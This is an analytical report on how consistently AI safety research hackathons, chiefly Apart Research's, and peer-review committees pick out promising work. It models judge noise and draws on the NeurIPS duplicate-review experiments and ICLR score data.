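# How reliably short research sprints and their reviews identify promising alignment work

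## What an alignment research sprint is and how its entries are judged

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to notice when they pursue something else. It is part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and the rules that governments and companies set for AI.

A research sprint, or hackathon, is a two- or three-day event in which teams do a small research project, usually on an AI safety theme, and submit a short report as their entry. Judges score the entries and pick a few for prizes, publicity and sometimes a place on a longer programme. Much of the public record comes from Apart Research, a non-profit that has run sprints since November 2022. By November 2025 it had held 45, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. Apart Research wants its sprints to find research ideas and researchers it would otherwise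 miss, and how well they do that depends on the judging.

### One sprint from sign-up to prize

Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon ran from 19 to 21 June 2026. Some teams worked remotely, and others met in person at one of 17 hubs in Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America. Each team had to finish a report of 4 to 8 pages within 48 hours. They submitted 216 reports, close to half as many as all of Apart's sprints had produced by November 2025.

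*Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes how one hub selected its participants before the sprint began. The hub received 179 applications for roughly 40 places. The application form asked which specific problem applicants would work on and how they would begin. Gelves, who organised the hub, accepted about 60 people, or about one in three, because some were likely to drop out, and favoured those who had already engaged with AI safety. Thirty-three came on the Friday, and 25 of them submitted the hub's 11 entries. Gelves holds that the question about a concrete project predicts the quality of an entry better than credentials do, but offers no comparison with the people the hub turned away.

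*Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (AI Safety México, Montalvo and colleagues, 2026) describes two hubs, in Mérida and Guadalajara, that ran at the same time with less experienced participants. Of the 106 people who registered, 65 attended, and they produced 19 entries. None had published or done research in AI safety before. During a three-hour rehearsal on the first day, the organisers learned that many participants expected to build a product. Mentors then steered the teams towards a research question.

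The steps after that were much the same everywhere. According to Electric Sheep and Apart Research's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the event page for the Bengaluru hub, teams chose a regional track, narrowed it to one problem, and produced a tool, an evaluation, a policy analysis or other research. They then submitted a PDF describing their approach, results and the implications. The Latin American hubs had agreed on four tracks: AI security, technical AI safety, responsible AI, and AI governance.

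Apart announced six winners and seven honourable mentions. Just under 3% of entries won, and 6% received either form of recognition. Apart had divided the winner slots by region in advance, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams took all three Latin American slots.

Two of those three worked at the Bogotá hub, and each won $1,000. One team assembled an open dataset of attacks that illegal armed groups in Colombia carried out with modified commercial drones, and analyzed the governance problem. The other winner, working alone, studied which steps in a language model's reasoning fix a social bias in its final output. The two projects differ almost entirely in method and subject, so a judge ranking them has to decide, among other things, how to weigh a dataset against an experiment on a model's reasoning.

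### What the judges score

Apart's sprints usually judge entries on some variation of three criteria. The first is whether the entry advances the sprint's topic. At an event on AI agents, for example, judges ask whether it teaches readers more about detecting or containing a dangerous agent. The second is whether the work would matter for AI safety if someone completed the project. The third is quality and reproducibility, which means sound execution, code that the judges can inspect, and results likely to hold beyond the cases in the report.

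The wording of the criteria varies between events. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) lists novelty, impact, rigour and clarity of presentation for an April 2026 sprint on AI and biosecurity. Clarity depends only on the write-up, so a team with a good idea but poor English could lose points that it would have kept under the other list.

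Judges can check execution, at least in part, against the report and the code. To score importance for AI safety, they have to forecast what a fuller version of the project would contribute, and they probably agree less readily on that than on whether an experiment had a control condition. The time limit also adds some luck. Teams with no working code on the last morning have gone on to win first prize, so a few good or bad hours can greatly change how an entry places.

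None of the criteria concerns the people on the team, although the main prize after the cash is an offer to the people.

### What the organisers do not disclose

In its public descriptions of its sprints, Apart does not state how many judges read each entry, how long a judge spends on one, or how it combines several judges' scores for the same entry. These details would be the most useful for estimating how much the results depend on chance, since an average of four independent judges' scores varies less than one judge's score.

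Head counts allow only a rough guess at how many judges read each entry. For the biosecurity sprint, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues expected more than 100 teams and had more than 40 judges. If each judge read five entries, each entry would have about two readers; at ten entries per judge, it would have about four. The Mexican hubs had more judges per entry, with 12 judges for 19 entries. The whole Global South event produced between about 860 and 1,730 pages, so reading everything carefully twice would have meant reading about 1,720 to 3,460 pages.

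Other competitions are more open about judging. HACC, a coding competition run by the state of Hawaii, tells entrants in advance that two technical judges will review each submission and that the technical score is the percentage of possible points earned.

Apart scored all 216 entries. The placements went into an internal catalogue for co-organisers, while the public announcement covered only winners and honourable mentions. Outsiders know about the ranking only from hub organisers who published parts of it.

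Even those parts show that the prize list and the score list differ. In Gelves's published figures for each hub, the only entry from Da Nang, Vietnam, placed in the top 5% (about 11 of 216 entries) but received no recognition. Cape Town and Ho Chi Minh City each had an honourable mention but no entry in the top 5%. The regional slots explain some of these differences, because a winner in one region can score lower than an entry that did not win in another. They do not obviously explain the honourable mentions, and the published accounts of the event do not explain how those were chosen.

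The same judges may not have scored every region's entries. The Bengaluru page promised review by judges from the team's own region. If other regions did the same, the worldwide ranking compares scores from different sets of people, and a lenient panel could raise the ranking of all its region's entries. In Gelves's figures, added up by region, 14 of the 45 entries from Latin American hub cities reached the global top 20%, against 10 of 52 from Asia-Pacific and 6 of 32 from Africa. Latin American teams may have done better work, and Bogotá, which had a long queue of applicants, supplied six of the 14. But lenient judges would produce the same pattern, and nobody outside Apart can tell which it was without each judge's scores.

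At the Mexican hubs, AI Safety México had judges on hand throughout the weekend while the teams worked, so not all the judges were strangers to the teams. A judge who has discussed a project with its team knows things that a second panel, reading only the PDF, would not. This may make the judge better informed or just more favorable to the team.

### From the sprint to a fellowship

For most winners, what can follow the sprint matters more than the prize money. Apart's 48-hour sprint can lead to the Studio, a programme of 4 to 6 weeks, and then to the Fellowship, which lasts 4 to 6 months and aims at a published paper. According to *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, Apart Research's page for prospective fellows, Apart usually invites the top 5 to 20% of projects to the Studio, and about 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship. The sprint entry serves as the application.

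Multiplying the rates implies that 2% to 8% of entries lead to the Fellowship. This estimate is rough because one rate counts projects and the other counts participants. At an event the size of the Global South sprint, the rates would mean 11 to 43 Studio invitations. An entry ranked 30th would get weeks of support at the high end of that range and none at the low end, so the cut-off matters as much as the score for a mid-ranked team.

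The Studio then acts as a second, slower round of judging. Invited teams have about two weeks to turn their entry into a polished post. In its *Blogpost Studio Application*, Apart Research says it hopes to see plainer language, a comparison with the closest earlier work, more samples and an analysis of uncertainty. It discourages teams from changing their method because they would probably take on too much. Teams that continue spend about four more weeks on a research proposal, and Apart invites those whose proposals suit it best.

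Apart Research describes the whole arrangement as a funnel with "a wide entry and a narrow exit". It considers it a feature that most teams leave after the sprint or the Studio, because it prefers to concentrate help on the projects and participants with the strongest fit. The design is sensible, since each stage gives Apart more evidence than the one before. If the judges overrate an entry, the Studio can correct the mistake within weeks and with modest resources, but Apart describes no later stage at which anyone would notice an entry they underrated. That team's remaining chance is to enter another sprint.

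### Three things "promising" can mean

In a 2025 funding request, Apart Research said its sprints aim to find both promising researchers and novel approaches. A judge who calls an entry promising may be referring to the researchers, the approach, or something narrower than either.

A judge who calls an entry promising may mean, narrowly, that the report is good. The team asked a clear question, ran a fair test and wrote it up honestly, and the result stands whether or not anyone continues the work. The judge may instead mean that the direction deserves more work, which can be true of a clumsy report on a failed experiment if nobody has properly tried the idea behind it. Or the judge may mean that the people are worth backing, since a team can show speed, care and good sense over a weekend even if its question leads nowhere.

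Apart Research can judge a participant favorably while rejecting their research direction. According to its *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, reliable and committed individuals may join another team even when Apart does not take up their proposal. In an earlier funding request, for 2024, Apart listed poor selection of fellows and its own lack of research taste as separate ways its work could fail. Its remedy for poor selection was to look at the research and collaboration skills that candidates showed during the sprint and in a trial phase after it. The scoring criteria, though, measure the report and the direction, so any assessment of the person has to be inferred from the entry or come from elsewhere.

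Other organisers judge entries differently. In *Hacking away at p(doom)*, Prince and Josh describe a 12-hour AI security hackathon that they ran to find founders while interning at Entrepreneurs First, a company that helps people found start-ups. They ran it with BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety. More than 160 people registered, and the two held calls with the most promising and admitted about 30, so they did most of their judging of people before the event. The dozen teams' projects had to contribute to AI safety or security and be commercially viable on a scale that would interest venture capital, so a careful negative result would have had no chance, however good the report.

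A student group at Georgia Tech instead used hackathon entries to select people for its AI safety fellowship. Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* describes the safety track the group ran inside a general AI hackathon of about 350 people. Sixteen teams submitted to the track, and Yixiong considered six of the projects solid or relevant and the rest very noisy, since teams could submit to as many tracks as they liked. The top two teams received cash and automatic admission to the fellowship the next spring. Almost any competent judge would have rejected the same ten weak entries, and ranking the other six was harder.

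That difference between discarding weak work and ranking good work appears wherever people have studied expert judgement of research. Nobody has published an experiment in which two separate panels judged the same sprint, so the evidence has to come from similar settings, mainly conferences and grant panels, and applying it to a weekend sprint requires inference. One question is reliability, meaning whether other judges, given the same entries, would choose the same ones. The other is validity, meaning whether the chosen reports, directions and people turn out better than those the judges passed over.

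## How disagreement between judges changes a shortlist

Suppose a second panel scored the same sprint entries without knowing the first panel's choices. The overlap between the two shortlists would depend on how much the judges' scores vary for reasons other than the work and on how short the lists are. A simple statistical model is enough to calculate both effects.

### A score as merit plus noise

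In the model, each entry has a merit, s. A judge's score, x, is that merit plus an error, e:

x = s + e

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) applies this model to reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. It draws each paper's merit from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of 1, and adds a separate, normally distributed error with variance v to each reading. If v is 2, differences between readings add twice as much variance to the scores as differences in merit do.

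Two judges who score the same entry have its merit in common and nothing else, so their scores correlate at

r = 1 / (1 + v)

This is single-reviewer agreement, which would be 1 if judges made no errors and 0 if their scores had nothing to do with the entry. It is 0.5 when v is 1 and 0.2 when v is 4.

Researchers usually estimate r from real scores as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between entries rather than between judges of the same entry. In grant review, an intraclass correlation of 0.75 means that 75% of the variance comes from the applications and 25% from everything else, such as a reviewer's scoring style or the order of reading (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026, *Why do reviewers disagree?*). This measure is stricter than an ordinary correlation, which can be perfect even if one judge always scores two points below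 another. That gap lowers the intraclass correlation, as it should, because a team that draws the harsher judge loses two points.

The variety of the pool affects r as much as the care of the judges. If v is 2.33, r is 0.30 in an open pool. Suppose an organiser screens applicants beforehand, as the Bogotá hub did, and this halves the variance in merit among the entries. Then r drops to 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.33), or about 0.18, even though the judges are just as careful as before. Statisticians call this range restriction. A correlation weakens when the data include only people or projects that already passed a filter.

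The same thing happens in real data. Among the four Norwegian funders that Hesselberg and colleagues studied, reviewers at the Foundation Dam differed least, with an average deviation of about half a point on a seven-point scale. Reviewers at the Kavli Trust deviated by a full point. Yet r was lower at Dam (0.18) than at Kavli (0.26), because Dam's scores covered a much narrower range. The reverse can happen at a sprint with a loose entry rule, such as the Georgia Tech event. Judges there would probably have a high r over all 16 entries, but that would be very little evidence that they could agree on the best two.

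### Three kinds of noise

The error term combines several things that an organiser would want to treat differently. *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes three, using the example of two criminal judges who each sentence the same ten defendants.

Level noise is the difference in average scores between tough and lenient judges. One judge might give the average entry 7 out of 10 and another might give it 5. If both read every entry, the ranking doesn't change, since the difference affects every entry equally. But sprints with a hundred or more entries have to divide them among judges, so a team can score two points lower because it was assigned the tougher judge. Separate regional panels would create the same problem between regions.

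Two judges who are equally tough on average can still rank the entries differently because they value different things, which is called pattern noise. A governance researcher might rank the Colombian drone dataset above the experiment on a language model's reasoning, an interpretability researcher might do the reverse, and each would probably repeat their ranking a week later. Sibony and Sunstein say that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three kinds of noise.

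Occasion noise is variation in how one judge would score the same entry at different times. A judge who reads an entry late on Sunday, after fourteen others, may give it a 5 when they would have given it a 6 on Tuesday morning.

An organiser can easily reduce level noise by subtracting each judge's average from that judge's scores. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that this would cut disagreement at the Norwegian funders by only about 1.5%. Sprint judges may differ more in severity, since many are volunteers with no shared training. But when a judge reads only five entries, their average is a poor measure of their severity, because a high average could also mean that the entries were unusually good.

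If the same judges scored every entry again, their scores would differ only because of occasion noise. A new panel's scores would also differ because its judges would differ in severity and taste. Teams don't choose who judges their entries, so r should account for all three sources of noise.

### What extra judges buy

When k independent judges score an entry and the organiser averages their scores, the merit stays where it was and the variance of the noise shrinks to v/k. The averages of two such panels therefore correlate at

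R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, where R is the reliability of a panel's average score and r is the reliability of a single judge's score.

Hesselberg and colleagues use the common convention that an R of 0.75 counts as good. By the formula, reaching that level takes 7 judges per entry at r = 0.30 and 13 at r = 0.19. For 216 entries, 13 judges each would mean 2,808 readings, or about 70 for every member of a 40-person panel, compared with 648 readings for three judges each.

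The first few extra judges help most. At r = 0.19, going from one judge to three raises R from 0.19 to 0.41, while going from 10 to 13 raises it only from 0.70 to 0.75. The formula holds only if the judges score independently. Two friends who discuss an entry before scoring it add less information than two independent judges, possibly not much more than one.

### A worked example with 216 entries

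The Global South sprint, which recognised 13 of its 216 entries, is a convenient example. The calculation ignores the regional winner slots and assumes that the 13 entries with the highest average scores are recognised. The figure of three judges per entry is a guess.

No sprint has published a value of r, so the values used here come from conferences and funders. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate 0.19 for first-round reviews at ICLR 2027, and 0.30 is about the top of the range at the Norwegian funders. The closest measurement for hackathons is in *How Do Hackathons Foster Creativity?* (Falk, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which two people with experience of judging hackathons scored 30 randomly chosen projects from one to five. The paper measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. With the scores sorted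 into "high" and "not high", kappa was 0.18 for novelty and 0.53 for usefulness. On the full five-point scale it was 0.04 and 0.12. None of these numbers can be used directly as r, because kappa is not a correlation, and the full-scale version counts a 3 against a 4 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. They still give some reason to doubt that hackathon judges agree much better than conference reviewers.

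They also suggest that r differs between criteria. Reinstein (2025, *Unjournal data update*) found the same for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research papers, mostly in economics and global health. Across 49 papers, a related agreement measure was 0.54 for the soundness of the methods and 0.19 for how far a paper advances knowledge and practice. If sprint judges are similar, they agree much more on an entry's execution than on its importance, and a single r for the total score does not show that difference.

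With r at 0.19, the noise variance in one judge's score is about 4.3 times the variance in merit. Averaging three judges lowers the ratio to 1.4 and gives an R of 0.57 / 1.38, or 0.41. Thirteen places for 216 entries means selecting the top 6%, and on a normal distribution that cut-off is 1.55 standard deviations above the mean.

Two panels' average scores correlate at R, or 0.41. One panel's average correlates with merit at the square root of R, or 0.64, because merit contains no noise. If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.41 puts about 1.3% of the 216 entries, or 2.8, above the cut-off on both panels, so a second panel would choose about 3 of the same 13 entries. By the same calculation with a correlation of 0.64, the shortlist would include about 5 (4.7) of the 13 entries with the most merit. The shortlisted entries' panel scores average 1.98 standard deviations above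 the mean. Multiplying by 0.64 gives their average merit, 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, which is near the 90th percentile.

| | 13 drawn by lot | 3 judges, r = 0.19 | 3 judges, r = 0.30 | 13 judges, r = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average score, R | 0 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Picks a second panel would choose again | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Picks that belong to the true best 13 | 0.8 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
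| Average merit of the picks | 50th percentile | 90th percentile | 93rd percentile | 96th percentile |

These figures are averages over many hypothetical sprints, and one real rerun at r = 0.19 could easily return only one of the 13, or five of them. They also assume that scores can take any value, whereas real forms have a handful of levels, which produces ties when there are few judges. When Arbuzov and colleagues simulated ICLR 2027, with about three reviews per paper on a four-level scale, 21% of the papers had an average rating exactly at the accept line. Organisers have to break ties at the cut-off somehow, which adds more noise.

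On these numbers, judges would pick fewer than one of the 13 winners, on average, from the weaker half of the entries, compared with six or seven in a random draw. But the list of winners is unstable. The best entry has only about a 60% chance of making it, and the entry that truly ranks 13th has less than a 25% chance. The 13 entries that just missed are on average not much worse than the winners, near the 81st percentile compared with the 90th. A prize is therefore decent evidence that an entry is good, but weak evidence that it is better than a particular entry without one.

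Thirteen judges per entry would give a reliability (R) of 0.75, which is "good" by the usual convention. Even then, a second panel would choose fewer than half of the first panel's winners.

### Why shorter lists are less stable

The selection rate matters as much as the judges do. With three judges per entry and r = 0.19, if a panel picks half of the 216 entries, a second panel would pick 64% of them again. If the first panel picks a fifth, the upper end of the share that Apart invites to its Studio, the second would pick 39% of them again. The figure falls to 21% for a shortlist of 13 entries and to 15%, or about one entry, for the six outright winners.

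A high score is partly merit and partly luck, and the luck does not carry over to a new panel. The 13 picks average 1.98 standard deviations above the mean with the panel that chose them. A new panel would on average score them 0.41 times as far above the mean, at 0.82, so most would miss the cut-off of 1.55. When a panel picks half the entries, its picks average 0.80, and a new panel would score them 0.33 on average. Most of them would stay in, because the cut-off is then the mean.

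The judges still beat random selection by a wider margin on short lists. Two random draws would repeat 50% of a list of 108 entries, while the judges repeat 64%. For the six winners, random draws would repeat 3% and the judges 15%. A repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of entries selected, which equals the overlap expected by chance.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulated conference with three reviews per paper and an r of about 0.29, a value fitted to an earlier experiment with duplicated reviews. The conference accepted roughly the top quarter of papers, and about half of those were accepted again in a rerun. Of the top 3%, which a conference singles out for special attention, 24% were chosen again if the reviewers' average scores decided, and 11% if senior reviewers made the choice and added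 noise of their own. If staff preferences as well as scores decided Apart's honourable mentions, the 13 would probably repeat less often than the table suggests.

The normal distribution may make the top of the list look less stable than it is. If one entry in a sprint is far better than the others, most panels will find it, and a shortlist of only that entry will have a high rerun rate. It is unknown whether sprints often produce such entries.

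### Judges who agree because they share a bias

The value of r doesn't depend on whether the judges are right. The simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues define merit as whatever the readers' judgments have in common, so a taste that every reader shares counts as merit. Reinstein similarly notes that The Unjournal's evaluators could agree because they share prejudices or misread a paper in the same way.

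Judges at a sprint might share a taste for fluent English, or for whichever research direction they work on. If a taste for polish, unrelated to the value of the work, makes up a third of the variance in what the judges share, the average score of three judges with r at 0.30 correlates at 0.75 with their common opinion but only at 0.61 with value. The average score of three judges with no shared taste and r at 0.19 correlates at 0.64 with value. The panel that agrees more would repeat four of its 13 picks, compared with three for the other panel, but would choose slightly worse work.

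Adding judges does not correct a taste for polish that they all share. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the mean squared error of a set of judgments equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Averaging reduces only the noise. Even with an unlimited number of these judges, the correlation between their average score and value would not exceed 0.82.

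Discussion can create this kind of agreement. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, fitted a similar model to ICLR scores recorded after reviewers had seen one another's views, and warns that the model then counts their convergence as information about the paper. Arbuzov and colleagues tested the effect of convergence alone by taking the score changes that ICLR reviewers made after discussion and applying similar changes to simulated reviews, with no new information about the papers. For 2025, agreement between reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged on the list fell from 61% to 58%. Real discussion can also correct misreadings, which the simulation leaves out. Organizers who want to know their sprint's r should still record each judge's score before the judges talk.

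### Judges who disagree because each sees something real

The opposite problem occurs when the model treats informative disagreement as noise. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used two panels that had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries. One AI judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts' ratings but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the AI judge did. Each panel was internally consistent, but the two valued different things.

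A sprint panel could easily combine two such groups. For example, half the judges might be machine-learning researchers and half might work on governance, with an r of 0.30 within each half and no agreement between the halves. If the organiser draws six judges at random for each entry, the average r is 0.15 and R is 0.51. If three judges from each half score every entry and the organiser keeps two separate lists, each list has an R of 0.56. The gain in stability is small, but the lists contain different entries. An entry that is two standard deviations above average on governance and average on machine learning has enough merit for the top 6% of the governance list. On the combined list it is 1.41 standard deviations above average, below the cut-off of 1.55.

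Kahneman defines noise as unwanted variability, and he told Nesterak that a team of people with different expertise should not all give the same judgment. Expertise may increase disagreement. At the Norwegian funders, reviewers the funders had picked for their subject knowledge disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. This is possibly because they notice problems that informed people disagree about, or because they receive the more difficult applications.

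Even when disagreement between judges is valuable, it does not help a team that drew the wrong ones. Hesselberg and colleagues argue that a process is unreliable if a different set of reviewers would probably reverse its decision, whatever the reason for the disagreement. That seems right when an organiser assigns judges at random and publishes one ranking. The organiser can keep the differing views and remove the luck in which judges an entry gets by giving every entry the same mix of expertise or by awarding separate prizes.

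The overall r doesn't show whether judges disagree because they are careless or because they have different priorities. An organiser with the individual scores could check whether governance judges agree more with one another than with machine-learning judges, if at least two judges of each kind scored the same entries.

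## What happened when conferences reviewed the same papers twice

The calculations above depend on how much independent judges agree, and the best direct evidence comes from academic conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice assigned a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees and compared their decisions.

At NeurIPS, three or four reviewers score each paper and write comments. The authors respond in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and an area chair (a senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends a decision. A duplicated paper goes through this process twice, with different reviewers and a different area chair each time.

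### The two NeurIPS experiments

In 2014 the programme chairs picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random to be reviewed by two committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes how they split the reviewers between the committees at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the same expertise. Before seeing the results, one chair guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers and the other guessed 20%. The median answer in a public forecast was around 30%.

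The two committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Both accepted the same 22 papers and rejected the same 101. Of the 43 disputed papers, one committee accepted 21 and the other accepted 22.

The 2021 programme chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as described in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They gave the two copies of each paper different reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs, and told none of them about the duplication, whereas in 2014 the area chairs had known which papers were duplicates. The submitting authors found out just before the reviews arrived, and the programme chairs asked them to answer each set separately.

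NeurIPS still had 882 duplicated papers when the reviews went out. Both committees accepted 99 of them and both rejected 462. Authors withdrew 118, and the committees disagreed on the remaining 203, or 23% of the 882. The conference had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the rate of disagreement had not visibly changed.

### How 23% disagreement changes half the list

In 2021, each committee turned down about half of the papers that the other accepted. The two committees made 401 acceptances between them (206 and 195), and 203 of those (50.6%) went to papers that the other committee turned down. These 203 papers were only 23% of the 882 submissions, because most submissions were either rejected by both committees or withdrawn.

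In general, if two committees disagree on a share d of the papers and each accepts a share a, then the share of the accepted list that changes is

d / 2a

In 2021, about 51% of acceptances did not hold when a second committee reviewed the same papers (0.230 / (2 × 0.227)). In 2014 the share was 49%, or 43 of 87 acceptances. The 2014 figure is less certain because it rests on so few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that between 38% and 64% of acceptances would survive a rerun. Huang warns that readers easily confuse the two experiments, because 50.6% is both the share of acceptances that held in 2014 and the share that did not in 2021.

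Two committees that accepted 22.7% of papers at random would have disagreed on 35% of submissions, and 77% of the accepted list would have changed. The real 2021 committees removed only about a third of that disagreement. This proportion is Cohen's kappa, which was about 0.35 for these committees. That is between the kappas for novelty and for usefulness from Falk and colleagues' two hackathon judges on the simpler high-or-not scale. The comparison is loose because a NeurIPS decision pools several reviewers.

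Rejections look much more reliable than acceptances, but much of their consistency comes from both committees rejecting most papers. In 2021, only 15% of the papers that one committee rejected got in with the other, compared with 23% if decisions had been random.

The European Symposium on Algorithms ran a similar test in 2018, on a pool closer to the size of a sprint. According to the University of Freiburg's page on the experiment, two committees each reviewed all 51 submissions to one track and each accepted 11. The conference took all 15 papers that either committee accepted, so 7 papers were on both lists. That is 64% of each list, compared with the 2.4 papers, or 22%, expected by chance. With lists this short, a difference of one or two papers would change the percentage a lot.

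The slides by Bast (2018) show that one of the committees had five papers that every reviewer clearly wanted and 34 that no reviewer championed. It then voted on the other 12 papers to fill its last six places. The other committee had four clear acceptances and 39 clear rejections. Both could reject most of the papers quickly, but neither had enough clear acceptances to fill half of its list.

### Spotlights and talks

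Most papers accepted at NeurIPS get a poster, some get a short "spotlight" slot, and a handful get a full talk, called an oral. Spotlights and orals are the closest thing at NeurIPS to a sprint's prizes, and their selection rate among the duplicated papers was about 3%.

One committee chose 29 papers for orals or spotlights and the other chose 25. Three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened at other cut-offs, using the area chairs' notes on which decisions could have gone the other way.

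| Papers on the list | Selection rate | Chosen again by the other committee | Chosen again by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3% | 11% | 3% | 0.08 |
| Accepted papers, without the borderline posters | 16% | 37% | 16% | 0.25 |
| All accepted papers | 23% | 49% | 23% | 0.35 |
| Accepted papers plus the borderline rejections | 34% | 57% | 34% | 0.35 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary, and kappa supports that. Relative to chance, though, the committees agreed most on the shortest list, where they had more than three times as many picks in common as a random draw would produce. That ratio is uncertain because it rests on only three shared papers. Either way, the 11% is the relevant figure for a winner who wants to know whether another panel would have agreed.

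The committees rejected 26 of each other's 48 spotlights (54%) and 177 of each other's 347 posters (51%). So a committee's choice of which accepted papers to make spotlights seems to have been almost no help in predicting whether the other committee would accept them. Orals may be different. In all six cases where one committee picked a paper for an oral, the other accepted it as a poster. If orals were rejected as often as posters, there would be less than a 2% chance of all six being accepted, which is some evidence that committees can recognise a few outstanding papers even when they rank them differently.

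The overlap is less than half of what Arbuzov and colleagues found for the top 3% of their simulated conference when it selected papers by average score, so scores alone probably don't explain why it is so low. Area chairs and programme chairs also considered things like how broad an audience a paper would interest, and Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that judging this is more subjective than scoring.

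The two committees also disagreed about which papers to flag for an ethics review. One committee's reviewers flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other's flagged 22, but the two groups had only three papers in common.

### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the chairs took the papers on which the two committees had disagreed, showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews, and asked them what had happened. They got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

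The comments described three situations. Sometimes one committee had just felt a bit more generous. Sometimes experts disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious a limitation was. And sometimes one committee had found a problem that the other missed, such as a wrong proof or very similar earlier work.

The notes that area chairs made at the time support the first explanation for some of the papers, but not most. Disagreement falls from 23% to 16% if posters marked as possible rejections count as agreeing with a rejection, and rejections marked as possible posters count as agreeing with an ordinary poster. The committees were further apart on the remaining 140 or so papers. On 24 of the 203, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. The survey answers probably overstate how defensible the decisions were, because people tend to stick to opinions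 they have already formed and more diligent area chairs may have been more likely to reply.

A separate survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors, which Beygelzimer and colleagues summarise, makes it harder to blame hurried reviewers for all of this. Co-authors who had written several papers together disagreed about which of two was better roughly a third of the time, even though they knew the work far better than any reviewer could. There may be several reasonable rankings of good papers rather than a single correct one.

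Reviewers' general severity seems to matter much less than their differing opinions of individual papers. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model to the roughly 6,000 reviews from 2014 and split the variance in scores into three parts. The paper itself accounted for 1.28, the reviewer's opinion of that paper for 1.27, and the reviewer's general harshness or leniency, called level noise, for 0.24, or about 9% of the total. Correcting for level noise would raise single-reviewer agreement only from 0.46 to 0.50.

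### Estimates from ordinary reviews

Reviewing papers twice takes a lot of extra work, and NeurIPS has published only two experiments that did so. In 2026, two groups tried to estimate how consistent review decisions are from the public reviews at ICLR, where only one committee reviewed each paper.

Huang used real review scores and accept or reject decisions from 2017 to 2025, covering 36,113 papers and 134,912 reviews. For each year, Huang estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, using a version of the merit-plus-noise model designed for scores limited to certain values. A second model, fitted to the real decisions, converted a committee's scores into an acceptance or a rejection. Huang then simulated two new committees for every paper that had received a decision and counted how often they disagreed.

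When the simulated committees had as many reviewers as ICLR used each year, they disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers. That is close to the NeurIPS results, although ICLR accepts a larger share of the papers that reach a decision.

Huang found no robust trend in disagreement. The estimated increase was about 0.25 percentage points a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. With the committee fixed at two reviewers, the estimate was 0.62 points a year, but about two-thirds of that disappeared when Huang put withdrawn papers back into the simulation. Authors with low scores have become more likely to withdraw, so the papers that remain are closer to the cut-off and harder to decide. With only nine years of data, the test could have missed a slow increase.

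Huang also checked the method against NeurIPS 2021. The real committees disagreed on 26.6% of 764 papers, excluding another 118 that were withdrawn and on which no disagreement was possible. The model gave a disagreement rate of 24.0% with three reviewers per committee, which is within the margin of error, and 21.9% with four, which is too low. The NeurIPS chairs did not publish the usual number of reviewers, but Huang inferred from public reviews that it was four. Adding randomness to the final decision raised the four-reviewer rate to 25.7%.

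The check can detect a model whose reviewers agree too much, but it is poor at detecting one whose reviewers disagree too much. When Huang made the simulated reviewers about twice as noisy, disagreement came to 25.6%, which also fits. Even random decisions produce a limited amount of disagreement, so committees that already disagree a lot cannot disagree much more. Huang's result therefore suggests that ICLR reviewing is at least this noisy, but it is not a precise measurement.

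Arbuzov and colleagues used the ratings that reviewers gave before rebuttal and discussion, and found lower agreement. Single-reviewer agreement fell every year, from 0.27 at ICLR 2023 to 0.19 at ICLR 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458.

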